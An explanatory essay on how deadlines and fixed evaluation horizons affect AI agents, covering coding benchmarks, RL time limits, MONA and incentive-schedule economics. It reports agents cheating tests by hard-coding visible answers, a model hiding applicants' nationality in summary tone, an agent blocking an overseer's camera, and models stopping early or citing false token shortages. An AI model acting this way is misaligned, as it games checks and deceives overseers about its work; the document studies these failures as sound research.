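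The researchers also measured two kinds of untidiness, erosion and verbosity. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with more than ten possible paths through them. Verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated.

| | AI agents | 473 open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

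In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds.

The comparison with open-source projects is rough, because many of those are large and old, while the agents started from nothing. It's also unclear how much the agents' early choices hurt their later work, since the later rounds may be harder. A cleaner test would compare two agents at the same round, one continuing from its own code and the other given a well-designed program. Orlanski and colleagues never replaced an agent's code, because they wanted each agent to work with the results of its earlier decisions.

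In a further experiment, the researchers told three GPT models to avoid redundant and overcomplicated code. Verbosity fell by 27% to 36%, so the models could write tidier code than they normally did, but quality still declined from round to round for two of the three. GPT-5.5 passed every test in 9.2% of rounds, down from 14.8% without the instruction. If tidier code had made later changes much easier, we would expect that share to rise, so these measures of code quality may not capture what makes a program easy to extend.

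A shortage of time doesn't explain the untidy code. GPT-5.5 took about six minutes a round, with a limit of two hours.

### Three reasons for a poor submission

An agent may submit poor work because it can't do better. It may also cheat on the tests, for example by writing code that returns the right answers only for the examples it can see. Or it may take shortcuts because it thinks it has little time left.

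Agents cheat often enough to make results hard to interpret, as peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests, but an overall cheating rate doesn't show whether an agent cheats more near the deadline.

A researcher can separate the three causes by giving the same agent the same half-finished program and changing only how much time it believes it has. An agent that lacks the ability should do equally badly either way, and an agent that cheats whenever it can should cheat equally often. If the work gets worse when the agent believes time is short, the agent is responding to the deadline. The actual time has to stay the same, because an agent with less time will finish less however it behaves.

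The results from METR and from Orlanski and colleagues show that passing a test is weak evidence of good code, whatever the cause. They can't show a deadline effect, because neither group varied the time.

### Unfinished work and false finishes

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks, such as repairing a data-processing program or reproducing an experiment. The agents typically had 90 minutes. Each task has several parts, and its score is the weighted average of their scores. For example, an agent that completes three of four equally weighted parts and earns half credit on the fourth scores 0.875.

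Li and colleagues counted a task as solved if it scored 0.95 or above. 6.4% of runs reached that threshold, and the best model, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks. Another 62.8% of runs made real progress that a pass-or-fail score would have recorded as zero. In *The Horizon Gap*, which covers 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also found that pass-or-fail results become less informative as tasks get longer.

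Partial credit also changes an agent's incentives near the deadline. Suppose an agent has ten minutes left and an hour of work to do. Under pass-or-fail scoring, honest work can no longer raise its score, but cheating might. With partial credit, the agent can still gain by completing one easy part. However, the grader still evaluates only what exists when the run ends, so the agent gets no credit for writing code that is easy to extend.

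Of 660 unsuccessful runs, 79% ended because time ran out while the agent was still working. That looks more like slow or badly planned work than winding down before the deadline. In another 19%, the agent stopped by itself. Li and colleagues call 14 of these runs "false finishes" because the agent had scored at least 0.75 and stopped as if the task were complete. Half of the 14 came from a single legal task, on which seven different models stopped with about 20 minutes left. Perhaps that task's instructions made it look finished when it wasn't.

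Agents also stop early when they can choose when to submit. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles rather than software tasks. The models had to work out hidden rules by experiment, such as how an imaginary organism passes on its traits. In one setting they had to use a fixed number of steps, and in the other they could submit at any time. On a puzzle about letter sequences, Qwen3-235B made about 99 tool calls per run in the fixed setting but 25 in the free one, and its score fell by 6.44 points. DeepSeek-V3 cut its calls in the genetics puzzle from 71 to 12 but scored slightly better, so submitting early isn't always a mistake.

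Luo and colleagues also gave one model, GLM-4.5, budgets of between 25 and 150 steps. Its score on a grid puzzle peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. On the genetics puzzle it did best with 25. More steps didn't reliably help, apparently because the model lost track of what it was doing as the record of its actions grew. It did better when the researchers cleared the record and had it continue from its notes. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the results point to a lack of ability. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They collected more than 3,100 runs and found that errors of planning and memory became dominant as tasks grew longer.

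An agent can't respond to a shrinking budget unless it notices the problem. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on SWE-bench and three other kinds of task, then replayed them in stages and asked each model how much more budget it would need. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every kind of task. In failed runs, after using 60% of the budget, the models usually still thought they could succeed, and they recognised the failure only in the last fifth. Such an agent could leave a half-finished program at the deadline without deciding to cut corners.

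### Changing how much time an agent has

*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) varies how long three coding agents had to write tests for Java and Python programs. With more time, up to ten minutes, all three produced far more tests that ran, so many of the failures under short limits came from a lack of time rather than skill. Because the experiment changed how much time the agents really had, it can't show whether knowing the limit also changed how they worked.

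*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and asked them to work for a stated time, with three different times for each task. The agents could stop earlier or continue past the stated time, up to a hidden cutoff. The longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest.

Claude Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed. When the requested time was 16 times longer, it worked only 1.9 times longer, and it overran the shortest requested times in 79% of cases. GPT-6 Astra followed the requests much more closely, finishing within 5% of the stated time in 63% of runs. But it didn't always use that time to improve its work. In the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, after Astra appeared to have finished, it went back over earlier work in 74 and waited in 14.

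Nearly two-thirds of tasks received the same score under the longest and shortest time requests, and about a quarter scored higher under the longest. In one task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Requests for shorter runs therefore lowered the measured quality of some work, but usually not by much. The benchmarks' scores generally wouldn't show whether the agents had written messier code in those runs. Asking an agent to work for a full 15 minutes also differs from warning it that nothing will count after 15 minutes.

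How an agent is told about its deadline also affects its behavior. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compares three ways of telling AI negotiators about a time limit: stating it once at the start, giving an exact countdown at every turn, and repeatedly reminding them to act with urgency. The urgency reminders had a stronger effect than the exact countdown. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), research agents that could see how many tool calls they had left chose different strategies when few remained. An experiment that mentions the deadline only once may therefore miss a response that repeated reminders would produce.

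The most direct sign that software agents respond to a limit comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task gradually fills it. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or stopped before finishing a task when it estimated that its window was almost full, even when much of it was still free.

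Cognition then turned on a one-million-token window but capped the model's use at 200,000 tokens. With the limit apparently much further away, the model behaved normally. Lack of ability can't easily explain the earlier behavior, because the same model did better work when the limit seemed more distant. However, Cognition tested a limit on text rather than time, describes only one model, gives no figures, and had a product to promote.

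The same method could test whether a deadline makes code harder to maintain. A researcher would give every agent two hours, tell half of them that only ten minutes remained, and then have a fresh agent extend each program. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied the stated time but didn't measure how easy the code was to extend, while Orlanski and colleagues measured ease of extension but didn't vary the stated time.

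## Training agents in episodes that stop at a time limit

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have learned in training to cut corners near an apparent limit, since developers usually train agents on tasks that stop after a set number of steps or tokens.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, and the value of a state is the average return from there. Training makes actions that lead to high returns more likely. Each attempt is an episode, after which the trainers reset the surroundings and start again.

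### Why the best action depends on the time left

If every episode stops at step *T*, the return from step *t* is

*G*(*t*) = *R*(*t* + 1) + γ*R*(*t* + 2) + … + γ^(*T* − *t* − 1) *R*(*T*)

Here *R* is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is the finite-horizon return, which includes no rewards after step *T*, just as the workshop manager's score includes nothing after day 365.

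*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that a time limit can make an agent's best action depend on how much time is left. In one example, a car is stuck in a queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit in time. At each step, it has a 50% chance of moving up one slot if it stays in the queue. If it overtakes, it has an 80% chance of moving up but a 10% chance of crashing. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because that gives it an 80% chance of reaching the exit rather than 50%. With two steps left in the same position, it should wait once and overtake only if it hasn't moved up, which works 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking immediately.

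In another example, which is closer to gaming, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, but the agent loses 1 point for every later step in the trap. With *k* steps left, jumping is worth 2 − *k*, so the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. The losses then fall after the episode ends and don't count toward the score. An agent that can't tell how many steps are left always makes the same choice, so it can do no better than stay put.

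### Real endings and cut-offs

Some tasks end at step *T*, as the simulation in CEO-Bench does on day 500. In other cases, the trainers interrupt a task that would otherwise continue. For example, they might reset a walking robot every 300 steps so that it practises from many positions, although they want it to walk indefinitely. Pardo and colleagues argue that the two cases need different treatment.

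Many training methods keep an estimate *V* of each state's value. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the state it has just left part of the way towards a target *y*:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α(*y* − *V*(*s*))

where α is the learning rate. The target is normally the reward *r* plus the discounted value of the next state, *s*′.

If the task really ends, the remedy is to tell the agent how much time is left, so that it can learn a separate value for each amount:

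- *y* = *r* at the end
- *y* = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′, *T* − *t* − 1) at every other step

If the trainers only interrupt the task, the remedy is to add the estimated value of the last state:

- *y* = *r* if the task itself ended, for example because the robot fell over
- *y* = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) at every other step, including a cut-off

Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. It gives the agent a terminal value that comes from its own estimates.

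Suppose a repaired machine saves $20 a day and γ is 0.99. If the workshop stays open indefinitely, the machine is worth $20 / (1 − 0.99) = $2,000. Suppose also that the agent has already learned this value, its learning rate is 0.1, and the trainers cut the episode off today.

| Treatment of the cut-off | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As an interruption | $20 + 0.99 × $2,000 = $2,000 | $2,000 |
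| As a real ending, with no clock | $20 | $1,802 |

In the second row, the agent marks the machine down by $198 although nothing is wrong with it. If every episode lasts ten days, one update in ten has the low target, and the estimate eventually settles at about $183. The agent would then refuse a $300 repair even on the first day. If the agent had a clock, the low target would affect only the estimate for a machine with one day left, which is correct if the workshop really closes.

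### What the trained agents did

Pardo and colleagues tried both remedies on small simulated tasks. In a grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, each move subtracted a point and episodes lasted three steps. The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed still. The agent without a clock moved toward a goal even when it could not get there in time. The agent that treated time-outs as interruptions headed for the more rewarding goal, which is the right choice if there is no real limit.

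They also gave a clock to agents learning 19 standard control tasks, and several learned better and more reliably. In one task, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. With a clock and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance, which the researchers call a "photo finish". The robot would fall if the simulation continued.

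An agent trained to hop indefinitely, in episodes of only 200 steps, kept hopping for at least a million steps when it used the estimated value at each cut-off. It clearly outperformed an ordinary agent that treated cut-offs as endings. So in these simple robots, a badly handled training limit harmed performance long after the limit was removed. The researchers didn't test an agent that had both a clock and the value estimate, so it's unclear whether the estimate alone would have stopped the dive.

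The estimate also has to be reasonably accurate, which is difficult if training never reaches the states that come later. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an alternative in which practice runs continue past the official limit until the ignored rewards hardly matter. If rewards are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, about 460 extra steps bring the total of the ignored rewards, after discounting, below 1 point. Those steps take little computation for a simulated robot but could take a great deal for a language model.

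Some training software now distinguishes real endings from cut-offs. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of programs for calculating how much credit each action deserves, assigns the next state a value of zero after a real ending but requires a separately supplied value after a cut-off.

### Step and token limits for language models

A language model often ends an episode itself by producing a marker that closes its answer. The limit is then a maximum, and trainers may want the model to respond to it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, a method that gives zero reward to any answer above a token limit and lowers the limit in stages, so that the model learns to reason more briefly.

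Attempts that are cut off often score zero, even when training isn't meant to encourage brevity. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) points out that an answer may get zero only because the limit cut off its last lines. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40% of answers were cut off at the start of training. Accuracy on the answers that finished began to improve only after about 100 training steps, which suggests the model had first been learning to finish in time.

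Pardo's remedy doesn't transfer directly to GRPO, a popular method for training language models, because GRPO doesn't estimate the value of unfinished work. It has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose one attempt is right and scores 1, one is wrong and scores 0, and two hit the limit. If those two also score 0, the average is 0.25, and training discourages them as much as the wrong attempt.

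Trainers can instead leave cut-off attempts out of the update. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, does this with a limit of 50 turns. An agent then no longer learns that running out of time is a failure. But it could learn to keep going until the limit to avoid giving a wrong answer, which is still penalized.

A limit can also discourage exploration, which takes time early and helps later, like the workshop repair. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment that cut some ten-turn attempts off at turn three. The more often this happened, the less credit the early exploratory actions received. The experiment recalculated credit on recorded attempts, so it shows what an agent would be taught but not how much it would learn.

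### Changing the limit during training

Several groups now start training with a short limit and lengthen it. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, gradually raises the limit to 75 turns because agents early in training mostly use extra turns to prolong failed attempts.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compares fixed and growing step limits for training agents that use websites. A model attempted tasks and then learned to imitate its successful attempts. On a benchmark of 427 web tasks, the model succeeded 55.8% of the time before training. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1%, while a fixed limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2%, apparently because the agent browsed aimlessly. A limit that grew from 10 to 30 gave the best result, 64.8%.

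Raising the time limit helps only up to a point. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained separate models with limits from 10 to 80 steps and gave attempts that were cut off a score of zero. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, the smaller model's success rate rose from about 17% with a 10-step limit to about 60% with a 30-step limit, then stayed level for limits up to 60 steps.

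Zhang and colleagues then adjust the limit based on the agent's recent successful attempts. They take the length that 90% of those attempts stayed within, add ten steps to get a target, and move the limit a tenth of the way towards it. If that length is 22 steps and the limit is 50, the target is 32 and the next limit is 48.2. The larger of their two models reached 77.9% on AppWorld with this method, compared with 67.5% when the limit simply grew and 65.8% when it stayed at 50.

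These experiments are good evidence that the training limit affects how well an agent performs, but much weaker evidence about how agents behave near a deadline. The researchers measured success and the number of steps, and didn't look for a change in behaviour just before the limit. A moving limit should make it harder to learn a trick that depends on one step, such as Hopper's dive at step 300. But an agent that knows the current limit could still learn to dive whenever little time is left.

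Rewards for partial progress would reduce the effect of a time limit, because an agent that ran out of time would still get credit for what it had finished. *h1* (2025) compares such rewards theoretically with an approach that needs fewer resources, which is to train a model on chains of school maths problems and lengthen the chains in stages. Neither approach rewards anything that happens after the episode ends.

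### Whether the habit carries over into real use

No study seems to have directly tested whether training with a fixed limit teaches language-model agents an end-of-episode habit that they then carry into real work. The closest result is in *Thinking vs. Doing*, where an agent trained with a limit of five steps often stopped too early in later tests, although it could have continued for much longer.

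The training limit influenced that agent, but the agent may not have learned anything about deadlines. It had practised only on successes of five steps or fewer, so it may just have learned to be quick. An agent that had learned to wind down would work normally at first and change its behaviour as the fifth step approached.

Reports of "context anxiety", Cognition's name for Sonnet 4.5's reaction to a filling context window, describe a late change in behaviour but can't show that training limits caused it. Cognition noticed that the model made fewer tool calls in parallel as the window filled, and guessed that training had made it aware of how many tokens those calls use. Anthropic, which makes the model, found that summarising the earlier conversation didn't help enough, so its engineers cleared the window and handed the work to a fresh agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports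 that the behaviour "was gone" in the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, and they no longer needed to clear the window. Whatever its cause, the behaviour isn't an unavoidable result of having a limit.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied six older models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The models sometimes gave up, citing a lack of tokens, when they had enough. This accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Answers that mentioned a possible shortage of tokens were about 15 percentage points less accurate than the same model's other answers on puzzles of the same size.

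The researchers then trained another model on correct solutions without such worries. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of worry fell from 63% to 34%. So training can reduce the behaviour, which makes it more plausible that training produced it. But the study didn't vary the limits under which the models originally learned.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one always with a limit of 50 steps and the other with limits that vary between 20 and 200. Both would then get a long job with no limit. If only the copy trained with the fixed limit started wrapping up around step 50, it would still be acting on the limit from training.

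### Rewarding each step for its expected future value

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a different kind of training reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to do something early on that earns it an undeserved reward later. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the agent gets credit only for

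immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is a person's or another model's judgement of how useful the action will be later, given without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a better set of tests that the researchers had held back.

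In the second setting, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality before deciding on a loan. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

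In the third experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's published data, that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

The result depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model later decided about each loan, the hidden nationality came back. Approval that ignores outcomes is also hard to produce. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent then never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath's training runs were very short, so the agent may have needed more training.

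MONA also keeps an agent from learning a brilliant strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good, and better approval can't fully remove this drawback. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be excellent. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and intend it for much more capable ones.

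None of the three experiments tested the effect of a deadline, so how MONA would change an agent's behavior near one can only be inferred. Suppose the workshop's agent considers the $300 repair on day 360. An overseer who expects the workshop to stay open might value the repaired machine at $2,000, making the repair worth +$1,700. An overseer who cares only about day 365 would still value the repair at −$200. MONA would therefore prevent a harmful wind-down only if the overseer considered what happens after the scoring date.

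MONA should help more against schemes that take several steps, such as building up a position for weeks to inflate the final figure, because the agent's early steps would earn no credit for the inflated figure. It would do little about one-step tricks. If an agent can raise its score on the last day by refusing a refund, the reward is immediate, and the overseer has to recognise the refusal as bad and mark it down. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that MONA only removes an incentive from training, so a model that learned to game deadlines in some other way could keep doing it.

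## Comparing scoring schedules

An overseer who cares only about day 365 will mark down a late repair, whatever the training method. The workshop's owner can address this by changing the schedule, which sets when to read the figures, how to combine them and when to reward the manager for them.

Two decisions are enough to tell the schedules apart. One is the repair on day 360, which costs $300 and saves $20 a day from day 361, so it's a good decision if the workshop stays open. The other is a trick in which the manager waits until day 366 to pay a $1,000 bill due on day 365, and incurs a $20 late fee. This keeps the cash balance $1,000 higher for one day but leaves the owner $20 worse off.

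A final snapshot of cash gives the wrong result for both, since the repair lowers the score by $200 and the late bill raises it by $1,000. Fund managers and European banks faced snapshots at quarter-ends, and there is better evidence that people game this schedule than that they game any of the alternatives. A snapshot is still easy to check, and it measures the right thing if the business really closes on day 365.

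### Averaging the balance

Suppose the owner instead scores the average of the 365 closing balances. The late bill now adds $1,000 / 365, or $2.74.

The repair lowers the balance by $300 on day 360, by $280 on day 361 and so on, down to $200 on day 365. These shortfalls add up to $1,500, so the average falls by $4.11. Averaging still penalizes the repair slightly, because it leaves out the repair's benefits after day 365.

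Averaging actually makes the wind-down start earlier. With *n* days left, the repair changes the sum of the remaining balances by

(*n* + 1)(10*n* − 300)

which is positive only if *n* is above 30. Under a snapshot the break-even point was 15 days. A manager who cares only about the average would therefore stop making this repair after day 335 rather than day 350. It's no longer enough to recover the $300 by the end, because the balance also has to spend long enough above its old path to make up for the days it spent below.

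Early money also counts for more than late money. A payment on day 100 appears in 266 of the readings, while one on day 200 appears in 166, so the manager scores higher by accepting $625 on day 100 than by waiting for $1,000 on day 200. Averaging therefore replaces the strong incentive to game the score in the last week with a weaker one that lasts all year.

The effect of averaging depends on what the owner averages. Average daily profit is total profit divided by 365, so using it doesn't change the manager's incentives. If the workshop starts with no money and earns $100 a day, the late bill raises both total profit and average daily profit by 2.7%, but it raises the average balance by only 0.015%.

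The best evidence for averaging is that British banks stopped cutting their repo borrowing at month-ends once they had to average their assets daily. That result covers only a few month-ends, and it concerns a level that regulators wanted to keep low throughout. It doesn't show how people would respond to an average of accumulated cash.

A surprise inspection has the same expected effect as an average. If the owner reads the balance on one secret day, chosen at random from the year's 365, delaying a $1,000 bill by one day has a 1 in 365 chance of adding $1,000 to the score. The expected gain is again $2.74, though the manager's score now depends partly on luck.

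### Stopping at a random moment

Random stopping ends the task at a moment the agent can't predict. For example, the task could stop with probability *p* at the end of each day, and the score would be the agent's cash at that point.

Final cash is the starting balance plus each day's cash flow up to the stopping day. Today's flow counts for certain. Tomorrow's counts only if the task survives tonight, which has probability 1 − *p*, and the flow *k* days from now counts only if it survives *k* nights. Writing *x*(*k*) for that flow, the expected addition to final cash is

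*x*(0) + (1 − *p*)*x*(1) + (1 − *p*)²*x*(2) + …

An agent that ran forever with a discount factor of 1 − *p* would maximise the same sum. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) prove this equivalence in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* and trace it to a 1970 book by Derman.

With *p* at 1%, the repair is worth

−$300 + $20 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −$300 + $20 × 99 = $1,680

The repair is worth this much on day 3 and on day 360, because the expected number of days still to come is always 99. The manager therefore never reaches a date at which to wind down. The repair stops being worthwhile only if *p* is above 6.25%, when fewer than 15 more days are expected. The fixed deadline has the same break-even point.

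Paying the bill late gains $1,000 today and costs $1,020 the next day, if there is one. The chance of a next day is 99%, so the expected value of paying late is $1,000 − 0.99 × $1,020, or −$9.80, and the manager should pay on time.

A smaller fee would change that answer. At *p* = 1%, delaying a cost by a day is worthwhile whenever the fee is less than about 1% of that cost. Some ways of inflating the balance cost much less. If the manager can borrow $1,000 at 10% a year, the interest is about 27 cents a day, or $27 over the 99 expected days, and the $1,000 will be in the account whenever the task stops. Random stopping therefore works well against expensive tricks that depend on timing, but it is nearly useless against cheap ones that the manager can keep up all the time.

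It also makes the manager impatient from the beginning. At 1% a day, a dollar due in a year counts for 2.6 cents. An investment of $300 that returns $5,000 after a year looks worth only $128, so the manager turns it down. With a fixed deadline, the manager could at least have made the investment on day 0.

The equivalence with discounting holds only if the chance of stopping is constant and the agent can't influence it. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that the equivalence can fail when termination depends on the state of the task or on the agent's actions. For example, if an evaluator draws the lottery once per tool call instead of once per simulated day, an agent can postpone the end by doing more with each call.

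Setting a maximum task length reintroduces a deadline. If the task is equally likely to end on any day from 301 to 400, a task still running after day 370 has fewer than 15 days left on average, so the repair is no longer worthwhile.

People cooperate more in games that end at random than in games of the same average length with a known end. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) ran a version of that experiment on six language models in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. They report that the models also cooperated more when future interaction was possible, but were less sensitive than people to changes in the game. But when Payne and Alloui-Cros raised the chance of ending from 10% to 25% per round, OpenAI's models became more forgiving, the opposite of what the theory predicts for a selfish player. A random end can change an agent's incentives as intended only if the agent reasons about it correctly.

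### Counting what is left

A terminal value keeps the known scoring date but accounts for what the business still has and owes on that date. If the score counts the repair's unused life at its cost of $296, the repair raises the score by $96. If the score also subtracts unpaid bills, the late bill doesn't change it, because the extra $1,000 of cash is offset by $1,000 of debt. On paper, this is the most attractive schedule because it scores both decisions correctly without waiting.

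But somebody has to choose the values. If the manager chooses them and writes $1,296 instead of $296, the score rises by $1,000 without any cash moving. Fund managers who pushed up closing prices did something similar.

Fixing the values in advance prevents this, but then the list is likely to be incomplete. Yan and colleagues, for example, give no credit for the customer goodwill that advertising builds. This goodwill halves about every 27 days in their simulation, so an advertisement in the last week would keep attracting customers for a month or two without adding to the score.

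The clearest experimental support comes from the simulated one-legged robot that kept hopping long past its training limit. However, its value estimate came from a simple task that it could practise many times, and nobody can practise valuing a half-finished research project that way. For simulated companies, the only evidence is the rescoring without stock, which also didn't change the sign of any agent's average effect on a rival in all 56 pairs.

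### Scoring more often

Suppose the owner scores each month's profit and pays the manager a fixed share of it. Delaying payment of a $1,000 bill on 31 March raises March's profit by $1,000 and lowers April's by $1,020, so the manager loses slightly. Delaying payment still gains $1,000 only at the end of the final month. The repair on day 360 still costs $200.

Now suppose the owner pays a bonus for reaching a monthly target, which creates twelve deadlines a year instead of one. A manager who is $800 short on 31 March can get the bonus by paying the bill late, but will start April $1,020 behind.

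In his Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) notes that a salesperson who has already reached this month's target, or can no longer reach it, gains by holding sales back for next month.

Measuring performance every day doesn't necessarily prevent gaming. Holmström discusses Wells Fargo, a US bank that measured its branch managers' performance daily while tightening their sales goals. Some of them opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank earned about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. Measuring more often didn't help detect the fake accounts because they looked like real ones on every day of the month.

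The evidence on company reports is mixed. American companies invested less after they began reporting more often, while British companies showed no significant change.

### Why linear rewards remove the gain from timing

What separates the monthly share from the monthly bonus is the shape of the reward. A linear reward pays the same amount for every extra dollar:

reward = *b* + *a* × total

Suppose a salesperson moves a sale from next month into this one by offering a discount of *k*, so the sale brings in *y* instead of *y* + *k*. This month's reward rises by *ay* and next month's falls by *a*(*y* + *k*), so moving the sale lowers the total reward by *ak*, however the month has gone so far. Under a bonus scheme, the change in reward depends on how close the salesperson is to the target, so moving a sale can raise the total.

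That follows from simple arithmetic. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, proved the stronger result that under certain conditions a linear scheme is the best available, even if the employer could base pay on the whole history of sales.

In the version Holmström explains in the lecture, the agent makes one sale or none in each period and chooses how hard to work after seeing everything that has happened so far. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning they dislike a given gamble equally however rich they are, and effort has a financial cost. Under these assumptions, a lucky January doesn't change how the agent responds to a bonus in February, so the employer solves the same problem every period and sets the same base pay and the same bonus per sale. Total pay therefore rises in a straight line with total sales.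 In a continuous version, effort changes the average rate at which sales build up but not the size of the random fluctuations around it.

The important assumption for deadlines is that nothing happens after the final period. Moving a sale between two scored months brings a gain in one and a slightly larger loss in the other, but moving a sale from after the last scoring date to before it brings only the gain, because the loss is never scored. A linear reward therefore removes the temptation to shift transactions at each month-end but not on day 365, when the late bill is still worth *a* × $1,000.

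The model also lets the agent affect sales only by working. If the agent can invent sales, a linear reward pays for every one of them. Holmström's answer is to make the reward weaker. In the simplest model, the best rate is

*a* = 1 / (1 + *r*σ²*c*″)

where *r* is the agent's risk aversion, σ² is the amount of luck in the measure and *c*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If *r*σ²*c*″ equals 1, the agent should keep 50 cents of each extra dollar. When the agent can also manipulate the measure, *a* should be below 1 even if luck plays no part.

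The assumptions are restrictive, and few people have exactly this attitude to risk. Holmström cites later work, including a 2015 paper by Carroll, that instead derives linear schemes as the ones that guarantee the employer the most in a largely unknown environment. The practical case for linear schemes is easier to make, since a flat commission would have removed most of the reason for the software vendor's costly quarter-end discounts.

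### Paying after the manager has gone

Under deferral, the manager leaves on day 365, and the owner reads the balance and pays on day 395. The repair has saved $700 by then, so it raises the score by $400. The late bill lowers the score by $20.

This works because the manager can't do anything during the last 30 days. If the same manager stayed in charge, day 395 would be the new deadline. It also works only for effects that appear within those 30 days, so a shortcut that causes a breakdown on day 400 still looks like a saving.

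Deferring only part of the reward weakens the protection. If the owner gives equal weight to the balances on days 365 and 395, the repair gains $100 but the late bill gains $490. The deferred amount must also depend on later results, unlike the crypto rewards that arrived a year later whether or not the depositor had stayed.

Under a clawback, the owner pays the manager on day 365 and takes the money back if someone later shows that the manager didn't earn it. Suppose the owner discovers the late bill six times out of ten and then takes back only the $1,000 gain. The manager still keeps $400 on average. To remove the temptation, the owner would have to catch every case or add a penalty.

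Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic CEO Compensation*, work out how long a chief executive's pay should depend on the company's results. In their model, the executive can work harder, save privately, or raise this year's return on the company's shares at the expense of a later year's. Their solution is an account of shares and cash from which the executive may withdraw only a fraction each year. This gradual vesting continues after retirement until any hidden damage has had time to appear.

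In one of their examples, an executive works for three years and receives income for five, and the damage from any trick appears one year later. Suppose a trick in year 3 adds 8% to that year's return and takes 10% off year 4's.

- Year 3's return affects pay in years 3, 4 and 5 with a weight of one third, so the trick adds about 2.7% to pay in each of three years, or 8% in total.
- Year 4's return affects pay in years 4 and 5 with a weight of 0.4, so the damage removes 4% in each of two years, or 8% in total.

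The executive gains nothing, but would have kept the whole 8% if pay had stopped depending on returns once the executive retired. The percentages are approximate because the model uses logarithms. An impatient executive cares less about later losses, so the later weights have to be larger.

The account also has to keep the executive motivated after the share price falls. In another example, the account holds $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash when the share price halves. The shares, now worth $3 million, are too small a stake to motivate extra work, so the account uses $1.2 million of its cash to buy more.

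Longer vesting exposes the executive to more risk, which the company has to pay for. Edmans and colleagues discuss other models in which early vesting is sometimes better for this reason. Their own scheme avoids part of the problem by letting the executive swap shares for cash inside the account, while the cash stays locked up. They assume that the executive neither quits nor gets fired, which is a large simplification for a scheme that depends on what happens after the executive leaves.

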